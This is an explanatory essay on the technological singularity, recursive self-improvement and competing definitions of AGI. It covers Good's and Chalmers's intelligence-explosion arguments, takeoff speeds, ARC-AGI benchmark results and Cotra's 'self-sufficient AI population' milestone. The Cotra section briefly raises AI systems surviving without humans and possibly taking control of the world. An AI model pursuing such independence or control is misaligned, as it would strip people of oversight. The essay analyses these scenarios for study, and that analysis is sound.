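# The singularity as a threshold of recursive self-improvement, and how it differs from artificial general intelligence

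## What AGI, recursive self-improvement and the singularity mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. The technological singularity, in the most precise of its several senses, is the point at which AI contributes enough to AI research to drive further acceleration by itself. The singularity is therefore an event in a process rather than a level of competence like AGI, though writers often treat the two as the same moment, when machines "catch up".

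Testing for AGI is different from testing for the singularity. To find out whether a system is an AGI, an examiner gives it tasks and compares its results with people's. This requires one system and an agreed list of tasks, though people disagree about what should be on the list. To find out whether the singularity has begun, the examiner needs to know how fast AI was improving a year ago, how fast it is improving now, and how much of the change came from better AI rather than from more researchers or chips. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI helps develop better AI, which then helps more, but this loop can run weakly for a long time. The singularity is the start of self-sustaining acceleration, when progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed.

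AGI and the singularity could each occur without the other. A machine could match people at everything while AI progress slowed because each further improvement had become too expensive. A machine that was superb at AI research but poor at most other work could in principle set off an acceleration in AI progress without being an AGI.

### Where the word "singularity" comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by growing without limit. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to human history in *John von Neumann* (1958), a memoir of his late friend. He recalled that the two of them had once discussed how technology kept speeding up, as if towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark is one sentence in a long memoir and does not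 mention intelligent machines. Ulam's wording also leaves open which of the two men chose the word.

Von Neumann described an idea much closer to the modern one in his work on automata, though without using the word "singularity". In a passage quoted in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), he argued that machines that build machines produce worse ones below a critical size, but that above it the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex than itself.

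The statistician I. J. Good applied the idea of an explosion to AI. His earliest known version is in a technical report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would then clearly occur. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he described the steps. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educate it, teach it how it is constructed, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. According to a note to the chapter, "explosive" meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He left open whether the change would come all at once.

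*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the famous statement of the idea. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. This condition is stricter than the one in the 1959 report, which required only a machine good enough to design a better one. Much of the later confusion between AGI and the singularity is already possible here, because Good's best-known sentence ties the start of the process to a very high level of general ability.

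The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge applied Ulam's word "singularity" to Good's idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used the name for the event of creating greater-than-human intelligence, because it was a point "where our models must be discarded". He listed four routes to it: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, computer interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

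Vinge read Ulam's sentence as a paraphrase of von Neumann, and thought von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress. Vinge himself called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity", but a few pages later he described the "intellectual runaway" in the same words. He doesn't choose between these two meanings of the Singularity, as a level that a mind reaches or as a self-reinforcing process.

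By 2007 the word covered so much that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sorted its users into three schools. Yudkowsky (2007) gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, and people can predict when new technologies will arrive |
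| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict what happens after smarter-than-human minds exist |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that improve on human intelligence can use the gain to improve intelligence again | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until physical limits intervene |

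As Yudkowsky pointed out, the schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 makes the kind of prediction that the event-horizon school rules out, and ignores the speed-up that the intelligence-explosion school expects.

Of these schools, only the intelligence explosion defines a threshold by its mechanism. Accelerating change describes a smooth curve, on which no point marks the start of something new. The event horizon school does identify a point, but defines it as where human predictions fail, whatever the cause. Yudkowsky compared an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average and grows if it causes more than one. Somebody could try to measure such a condition, at least in principle.

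(Yudkowsky also credited Vinge with coining the word. Ulam had printed it 35 years earlier, and what Vinge added was the link to superhuman intelligence.)

According to the introductory site AISafety.info, people who work on AI alignment no longer use "singularity" much, because it has had too many meanings. "Intelligence explosion" has remained more common, usually for a self-sustaining acceleration that carries AI far beyond human ability. In 2026, "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) took over. A newsletter article that June was titled *RSI Is the New AGI*.

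### Three uses of "recursive self-improvement"

The newer term, RSI, also lacks a single agreed meaning. At least three were in use during 2026, and they differ in what must be true for RSI to count as happening.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives RSI its widest meaning in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applying the term to any case where AI helps to build better AI, even if humans still do almost all the work or the gains quickly fizzle out. By this definition, RSI has been under way for years. Ord's examples include a 2016 system that found better methods for training neural networks and a 2022 system that designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices.

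Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the company's research institute, defines RSI much more narrowly, as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says that "we are not there yet". In this sense RSI is the full automation of AI research.

The third use requires acceleration, whoever does the work. Yampolskiy has an older, strict version, in which a recursively self-improving system must get "better at getting better". Inventing a faster kind of memory counts, but buying more memory does not, because it leaves the system no better at improving itself. His example of repeated self-improvement without acceleration is a program that makes other programs run faster and is then applied to its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20 per cent and the second by 3 per cent, and after a few more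 there is nothing left to gain.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found the term used so inconsistently that they set it aside. If RSI means a technology contributing to its own improvement, they note, it applies to almost every technology since the dawn of humanity. They ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, and define it by holding human labour, training compute and other outside inputs constant and checking whether AI alone is enough to make progress speed up. (They also reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is stricter than most people's usage.)

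A hypothetical laboratory shows how these meanings differ. Suppose it has a fixed number of researchers and chips, and takes twelve months to produce each new AI system. People spend six of those months writing and running code, and the other six choosing experiments and judging results. Now the laboratory's AI takes over the coding. Even if it does this instantly, the cycle still takes at least six months because the human work is no faster. Progress therefore at most doubles in speed, and only once. Ord would call this RSI. It isn't full automation, because people still choose the experiments and judge the results, and it isn't self-sustaining acceleration, because nothing makes the next cycle shorter than six months. Favaro and Clark describe a mild real case of this limit at Anthropic, where human review of code became a bottleneck as AI wrote more of it.

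Now suppose the AI also chooses the experiments and judges the results, replacing the thousand researchers. The laboratory then does RSI in the narrow sense of full automation. Its progress accelerates only if its research productivity grows faster than the work needed for each improvement. Suppose each new system makes the laboratory 10 per cent more productive at research, but the next improvement of the same size takes 20 per cent more work than the last because the easy ideas have gone. If the first fully automated cycle takes twelve months, the second takes about 13.1, the third 14.3 and the fourth 15.6, so progress slows even though no humans are involved. If each improvement instead takes only 5 per cent more work than the last, the cycles take 12, 11.5, 10.9 and 10.4 months, and the acceleration is self-sustaining.

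These figures are invented, but the possibility is serious. Cunningham and colleagues stress that full automation may not lead to an explosion if ideas become harder to find or if some input, such as computing power for experiments, slows the loop. Favaro and Clark expect the supply of computing power, or the speed at which AI found ways to use it more efficiently, to determine the pace of progress in a fully automated laboratory.

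Acceleration is also possible without full automation. The definition requires the number of human researchers to stay fixed, but that number could be a thousand rather than zero. If better AI let those thousand people direct more and more research, the cycles could keep shortening for a while as they all kept working.

Public discussion switches between these meanings, sometimes within one article. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* used RSI to mean "AI contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself", which is close to Ord's wide sense. The same article reported Clark's estimate of a better than 60 per cent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. This estimate is about full automation, and one could accept it but still doubt that progress would then speed up. A month later, Scientific American described Anthropic's RSI as the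 point at which systems can build their successors "with little human input". That is a weaker condition than Anthropic's "fully autonomously", and the article doesn't specify how little is enough.

### Fast and abrupt are different properties

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People have long argued over whether it will be "fast" or "slow", but they don't always mean the same thing by those terms. Matthew Barnett wrote *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* because, when he asked people who had taken a side to make the terms concrete, he found they meant something quite different from what he had supposed.

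Most of the difficulty in discussing a takeoff comes from two properties, its duration and its smoothness. Duration is how many months or years the takeoff lasts. Smoothness is whether ability climbs through all the intermediate levels or jumps over them. A textbook chapter by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes a smooth takeoff as one in which someone who extended the existing trends would have seen each step coming.

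A takeoff can be both smooth and very fast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares this to Everest, which is steep even though every spot is only slightly higher or lower than the spot a millimetre away. He was writing about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. People had been calling such forecasts "slow takeoff", a name Davidson rejects.

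The label owes much to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains his version in terms of world output, which now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano expects output to double within four years before it ever doubles within one. "Slow" here means that the world economy's annual growth rises from roughly 3 per cent now to about 19 per cent for a period before it reaches 100 per cent.

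The opposite combination, a takeoff that is abrupt at the start but slow overall, is harder to picture but coherent. A single discovery might lift AI well past human researchers in a week, and the next comparable advance might take thirty years.

Neither property shows whether RSI is at work. AISafety.info notes that ordinary improvement of AI by humans could produce a sudden leap, as Yudkowsky now expects, and that RSI could begin gradually. Christiano expects a "slow" takeoff and also thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely.

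The start of self-sustaining acceleration seems to have a definite threshold, which AGI lacks. In Yudkowsky's chain reaction, it is the point at which each improvement leads, on average, to one further improvement. But AI could cross that threshold gradually. The average could rise from 0.9 to 1.1 over several years, with no visible change on any particular day and every estimate too rough to tell the two figures apart. Can people really define this threshold more exactly than AGI, and recognise when AI crosses it?

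## Why AGI has no agreed threshold

People have used the term AGI for more than twenty years without agreeing where its threshold lies. Mark Gubrud proposed an early definition in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, but the term caught on later, through a book title. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI", and Goertzel asked friends for something less controversial. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". According to the blog New Savanna, which tells the story, the term was aspirational rather than technical, since it referred to no particular technology. Researchers and companies have since defined it in ways that measure different things.

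### What four definitions measure

The best-known definition of AGI, in OpenAI's 2018 charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI doesn't specify how to measure "most". Suppose an AI outperforms people at all desk work and no physical work, in a country where desk workers are 45 per cent of the workforce but earn 60 per cent of the wages. The AI would be an AGI if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by number of workers. The charter also doesn't list the tasks, set a maximum error rate or name a judge, so anyone who claims that an AI qualifies must supply all of these. In *Our vision for the future of AGI*, OpenAI defines AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work.

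Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris et al., 2023) replaced the single threshold with a grid of performance against generality. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise the performance levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, a "Competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Below these is "Emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person, which the general chatbots of 2024 had reached. Comparing systems with skilled adults sets a much higher standard than comparing them with all adults. Most people can't translate Finnish, so even a poor machine translator outperforms the median adult, but to count as Competent it has to match the median person who knows Finnish.

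This scheme has five grades of performance but only two of generality, "narrow" and "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this and propose five degrees of generality as well, according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Applying the scheme also requires choosing the tasks and finding skilled adults for comparison. Google researchers returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a taxonomy of cognitive abilities. They wrote that existing tests still missed parts of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people, which are needed to calculate a percentile.

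*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It tests for ten cognitive abilities drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model that psychologists built from decades of intelligence-test results. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the score, and only a total of 100 per cent is AGI. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. The framework describes tasks rather than supplying a fixed dataset, so anyone may do the grading, and two graders can reach different totals.

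Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable. Their comparison group is also more demanding than it sounds, because full marks represent mastery of every tested ability, and many well-educated adults would presumably fall short. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of rival definitions, adds that even if a standardised test measures an ability well in people, it may not measure the same ability in a machine.

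The AI researcher François Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than the skills it already has. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, defines AGI as AI that can learn whatever people can learn, and do it "as efficiently as a human". *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the foundation's latest test, a set of small puzzle games on a coloured grid. Players get no instructions and have to work out even the goal themselves. For each level, the scorer divides the number of actions in the human baseline by the number the AI used, and squares the result. An AI that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25 per cent for that level. To pass, an AI has to match human efficiency across games it has never seen.

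The foundation decides who passes, using games that it keeps private. It counts only moves in the game, so thinking between moves does not affect the score. Ten members of the public try each game, but the baseline for a level comes only from those who finished that level. A game qualifies if two of the ten solve it completely. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that some people have solved each game.

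This distinction mattered a lot on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), panels of people together solved every puzzle, while the average individual solved 60 per cent. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed the Chinese model Kimi K3 at 60.4 per cent, level with the average person but far behind the panels.

### One model, four verdicts

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI announced near-perfect scores on several hard tests, and its executives suggested that the release could mark the arrival of AGI, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The four definitions give different verdicts on it:

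| Definition | Required to pass | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Strong at software and other professional work, but no result on OpenAI's own test of job tasks | Undecided |
| "Levels of AGI", Competent grade | Match the median skilled adult on most tasks | 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but no agreed list of tasks | Undecided |
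| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks in all ten abilities | Its predecessor GPT-5 got nothing for storing long-term memories | Fails, unless memory has gone from zero to full marks |
| Chollet, as tested by ARC-AGI-3 | Learn new games with as few actions as people | 62.7% in one test setup and 99.9% in another | Depends on the setup |

The missing job-task result is for GDPval, a test OpenAI uses to compare AI's work with that of professionals. EconoTimes (2026) noted the gap in an article on Astra's puzzle-game scores. OpenAI could have published evidence directly relevant to its own definition of AGI, but the public debate was mostly about puzzle games.

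In those games, the two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the other preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compresses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in OpenAI's preferred setup, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard one.

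ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, and Astra fails by that rule. But a human tester doesn't forget their thoughts after every move, so the more generous setup is arguably the fairer comparison. In that setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, but it was much more expensive. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. Whether Astra learns "as efficiently as a human" therefore depends on whether efficiency is measured in actions or money.

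These choices matter more because an AI's abilities rise very unevenly, a pattern that researchers call "jagged". If they rose together, an AI would cross every proposed threshold at about the same time. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a total of 57 per cent, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, seven points out of ten for reasoning and zero for long-term memory storage. If they had scored it by its weakest ability, it would have got zero. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that under equal weights a system that cannot retain any new information loses only ten points, and asks whether such a system is generally intelligent at all. Hendrycks and colleagues raise the same worry. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, and recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

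Even tests by the same designers can give very different results. The three ARC-AGI tests are all supposed to measure the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, but in November 2026 ARC Prize listed Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, at 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

### How quickly the ARC tests fell

Chollet published the first ARC test in 2019, and it remained difficult for about five years. The winner of the 2020 competition solved roughly 20 per cent of its puzzles by brute-force search, and the top score in the 2024 competition was 55.5 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation released a harder version in March 2025. That May, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported a score of 3 per cent for OpenAI's o3, low enough to be noise. Fourteen months later, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent.

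ARC-AGI-3 remained difficult for AI models for about half a year. In March 2026 the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 per cent in July and Astra scored 62.7 per cent at the start of September. News reports often compare the 7.8 with Astra's 99.9, which overstates the jump because the 99.9 came from a different harness. By mid-November, ARC Prize listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at above 97 per cent.

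Much smaller systems have done well too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in this year's competition passed 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 with programs that run offline. The winner scored 91.25 per cent, up from 24.03 per cent for last year's winner. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using an openly available Chinese model and one graphics card. Frieder attributes the result to many separate design and training choices.

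It's hard to tell how much of this progress is general. Competitors build their systems for these tests, and the foundation had warned in March that such engineering can raise a score without improving performance at anything else. General-purpose models may also have seen similar puzzles in training. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier version of the test, the model used ARC's numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the training data contained many ARC puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 makes this kind of preparation harder by using private games that are deliberately different from the public ones, but developers can still train models on similar games they make themselves.

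ARC Prize calls the remaining gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target" and designs a new test when models catch up with the old one. This is a sensible way to run a series of benchmarks, but it means no score on any one of them establishes AGI. The foundation said so before Astra's result and repeated afterwards that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement.

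### Has AGI arrived?

Before Astra, some people already thought AGI had arrived. In late 2025 the policy writer Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, disagreed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She wrote that Opus 4.5 couldn't run a vending machine profitably, and that AI agents were still worse than people at learning on the job and remembering things flexibly over long projects.

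OpenAI's claim was less definite than the headlines. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. An era is easier to announce than a threshold because nobody can check a model's results against an era.

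In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) settled on the label "Proto-AGI" for Astra. Bauschard grants that Astra is a major advance in rapid learning and computer use, but finds no public evidence yet of open-ended invention, robust ability across the full range of real life, or superiority at most economically valuable work.

One argument that AGI has not arrived has become weaker. *ARC-AGI-3* argued that models reason well only in fields where they already have plenty of knowledge and exact feedback, whereas human reasoning doesn't depend on knowing the field. Six months later, Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions, in fewer moves than most of the human players who succeeded. The argument that models lack real memory has held up better. Astra's better harness keeps a long conversation in view. Hendrycks and colleagues call this technique a "contortion",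 a strength that covers for a missing ability, and they doubt it can replace real memory on tasks that take weeks.

Others would drop the term, or at least stop organising research around it. In 2022 Jack Clark of Anthropic called AGI a "shibboleth" that people use to tell who belongs to which group. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) collects definitions that range from intelligence with flexibility and reliability "comparable to (or beyond)" a human's to AI that outdoes the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, and years of progress could separate those two. OpenAI now gives AGI less weight than it did in 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

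### Self-sufficiency as a replacement

Cotra also tries to avoid the term AGI, and proposes a different milestone, a "completely self-sufficient AI population". This means AI systems that, together with their chips, factories, power plants and robots, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz for silicon wafers, make new chips and find substitutes when materials ran out. She thinks this could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

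The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI that could run a power station doesn't meet it if people still run every station and there are too few robots to replace them. Cotra sees this as an advantage because she expects companies to automate quickly once they can, and anyone who doubts that really disagrees with her about the future. Many people who think AGI is already here would find her forecast absurd, so asking about this milestone reveals disagreements that the word "AGI" hides.

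Nobody can run the experiment, and Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which a few people still do odd jobs throughout the system and it isn't clear whether the AIs could manage without them. The milestone also comes very late, since AI could transform most office work, or even take control of the world, while still depending on people for physical labour. Cotra defines the milestone by survival and growth, and although she expects such a population to set off an intelligence explosion, she deliberately leaves that out of the definition.

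### Why the notion is still useful

AGI has no exact threshold, but some cases are clear, just as people can tell a hamlet from London without agreeing on how many houses make a town. Neither GPT-4 nor AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, meets any of the four definitions. A system that could learn any job as quickly as a good new employee, remember what it had learned and then do the work better than experienced staff would meet all four. People disagree about the systems in between, which include the best models of late 2026.

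Broad competence is also what matters most for work and society. An AI that does nine-tenths of a job but can't remember last week's instructions still needs a person to work with it, so the employee's situation is very different than if the AI needed nobody. A rough idea of this breadth is enough for many purposes. Bauschard, who writes about education, argues that AI can make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete well before it satisfies every philosopher's definition of AGI.

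Breadth is much less informative about whether AI will speed up its own development. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Recursive AI", for AI that fully automates AI research, which they say could arrive before or after AGI.

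## The argument that machines designing machines leads to runaway growth

An AI that automates AI research would matter far more if it also set off runaway growth. The classic argument that it would is the one Good published in 1965. It takes up two sentences, and writers on self-improvement still start from it, as Salvaggio does in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In steps, it goes like this:

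1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines.
2. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
3. The better machine can design a better one still, and so on, which produces an intelligence explosion.

Good left the reasoning behind step 2 unstated, but the philosopher David Chalmers gives it in *The Singularity* (2010). The machine is the best design people have produced, so if it is a better designer than they are, its own best design will be better than the machine itself.

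Step 3 does not follow from the first two steps. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence, and its successors score 110, 115, 117.5 and 118.75. Each machine is better than its designer, as Good's reasoning requires, but if the gains keep halving, the scores never reach 120. An explosion requires gains that continue and stay large, and the first two steps include no claim about the size of the gains.

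### Chalmers's repair

To close the gap, Chalmers distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" exceeds the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. He then argues:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
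4. So there will be AI++.

He attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every line, and takes "soon" to mean within decades.

Chalmers bases the claim that there will be AI partly on evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. He argues that engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. However, he wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him.

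The step from human-level AI to AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, depends on what David Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, since parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Copying a human brain in software may not be either, because beyond some point a more accurate copy wouldn't be more intelligent. Machine learning is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's AI systems come from machine learning, so this step of the argument now looks fairly secure.

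The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's explosion. Chalmers adds the premise missing from Good's argument, the "proportionality thesis" that if one designer is 10 per cent more intelligent than another, the best system it can design is at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the other's best.

The conclusion then follows by induction. Suppose people can build a system 1.1 times as intelligent as they are. By the proportionality premise, the best system it can design is at least 1.1 times as intelligent as the best that people can design, and therefore at least 1.1 times as intelligent as its designer. The same reasoning applies to each later system. After n generations, intelligence is at least 1.1ⁿ times the human level, which eventually exceeds whatever level counts as AI++.

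Chalmers points out that the premise only has to hold for some kind of system that people can build, and for enough generations. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, and each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough to get there from the human level. A system well below the human level could in principle also start the process, provided it could improve itself or design better systems. So even in Chalmers's version, the loop doesn't strictly need AGI to get going, although he thought people were the clearest example of a system able to start it.

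Chalmers admits that the argument depends on how one measures intelligence. Suppose each generation doubles its score on one scale, from 2 to 4 to 8 to 16. On a logarithmic version of the scale, the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the gains are 100 per cent, then 50, then 33. The premise therefore holds only on the first scale. Chalmers restricts the argument to scales that fit our ordinary judgements of intelligence. He also offers a version that replaces intelligence with a narrower ability, such as programming.

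Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that stops a system from using its ability to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a ban could do this, and AI+ systems might also be disinclined to build their successors. Chalmers thought the process was most likely to stop because of a lack of motivation or active prevention. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States wouldn't impose one, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build such systems first.

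If returns diminish too quickly, the systems lack the ability to keep producing large gains. This makes the proportionality premise false, so diminishing returns are not a defeater. A shortage of energy or chips is harder to classify. Chalmers treats it as a defeater but grants that one could equally say the system never had the ability.

### Compounding and shrinking gains

Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument itself. His example is a 10 per cent gain that leads to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The table compares this with other patterns, taking the starting level as 1.

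| Gain in each generation | Level after 10 generations | Eventual level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, ... | 2.59 | No limit; passes 100 in generation 49 |
| 10%, 9%, 8.1%, ... (each nine-tenths of the last) | 1.88 | Stops at about 2.65 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, ... (each half of the last) | 1.21 | Stops at about 1.21 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, ... (10% divided by the generation number) | 1.33 | No limit, but takes about 620 generations to double |

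With constant gains the growth never ends, while with halving gains the whole process adds only about 21 per cent. When each gain is nine-tenths of the last, growth at first looks much like growth with constant gains. After three generations the two have reached 1.30 and 1.33, a difference that would be very hard to detect with any real measure of AI ability. Yet the constant pattern later passes 100, while the shrinking one never triples. The last row shows that growth "without limit" can still be far too slow to count as an explosion.

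Chalmers expected a 10 per cent gain in intelligence to bring breakthroughs worth more than 10 per cent in the next generation. As evidence, he argued that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. This example is very little support for the premise on which the whole argument depends. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on this premise.

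### Yudkowsky on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the premise as a question about investment. An AI does some thinking and uses the results to get more computing power, faster chips or better algorithms, which allow it to do more thinking. The size of the explosion depends on how much extra thinking the AI gets back for what it puts in, which he calls the return on cognitive reinvestment. Using his chain-reaction comparison again, he describes three cases, which differ in the value of k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces.

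If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose each equal step of progress needs exponentially more computing, so an effort of w returns only log(w). If w is 1,000, the first return is 6.908, using natural logarithms. If the AI reinvests it, the return rises to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. Under this assumption, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one copy.

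If k is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion". AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental work and the economy grows faster, perhaps doubling every few months, but no single AI matters much compared with everything else. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he had debated how abrupt the change would be.

The third case, with k well above 1, is the explosion. Yudkowsky's main argument for it is that all technological progress so far has come from essentially the same human brain. People invented agriculture, science and computers, and each invention helped with the next, but nobody could use these advances to enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons. An AI could make the equivalent improvements to itself. Past growth therefore shows how technology advances when researchers cannot improve their own brains.

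Yudkowsky makes the point with Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. When he first met the futurist Ray Kurzweil, Kurzweil had a chart on which the trend continued unchanged past the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky asked whether that made sense. The pace of chip-making depends on the engineers, and engineers who ran on the new chips would think faster with each generation. If human engineers take eighteen months to double the speed of chips, engineers running at twice the speed should need nine months for the next doubling. He doesn't trust these exact figures. But for the old pace to continue, chips would have to become much harder to improve just when AIs started designing them, and he sees no reason to expect that coincidence.

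This is a good argument against assuming that the old trend will continue. It's a weaker argument for a high k, because it doesn't establish how steeply the difficulty was already rising. Yudkowsky's list of historical evidence is mixed. Human evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to reach *Homo erectus*, which suggests that better brains did not become drastically harder to find. But exponentially more computing lets a chess program search only linearly further ahead. He concludes that no single law covers all these cases and that researchers need a model of the underlying causes.

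### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he attacks the growth assumption. He defines an explosion as requiring growth to accelerate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such a claim needs extraordinary evidence. This general demand raises how much support the proportionality premise needs.

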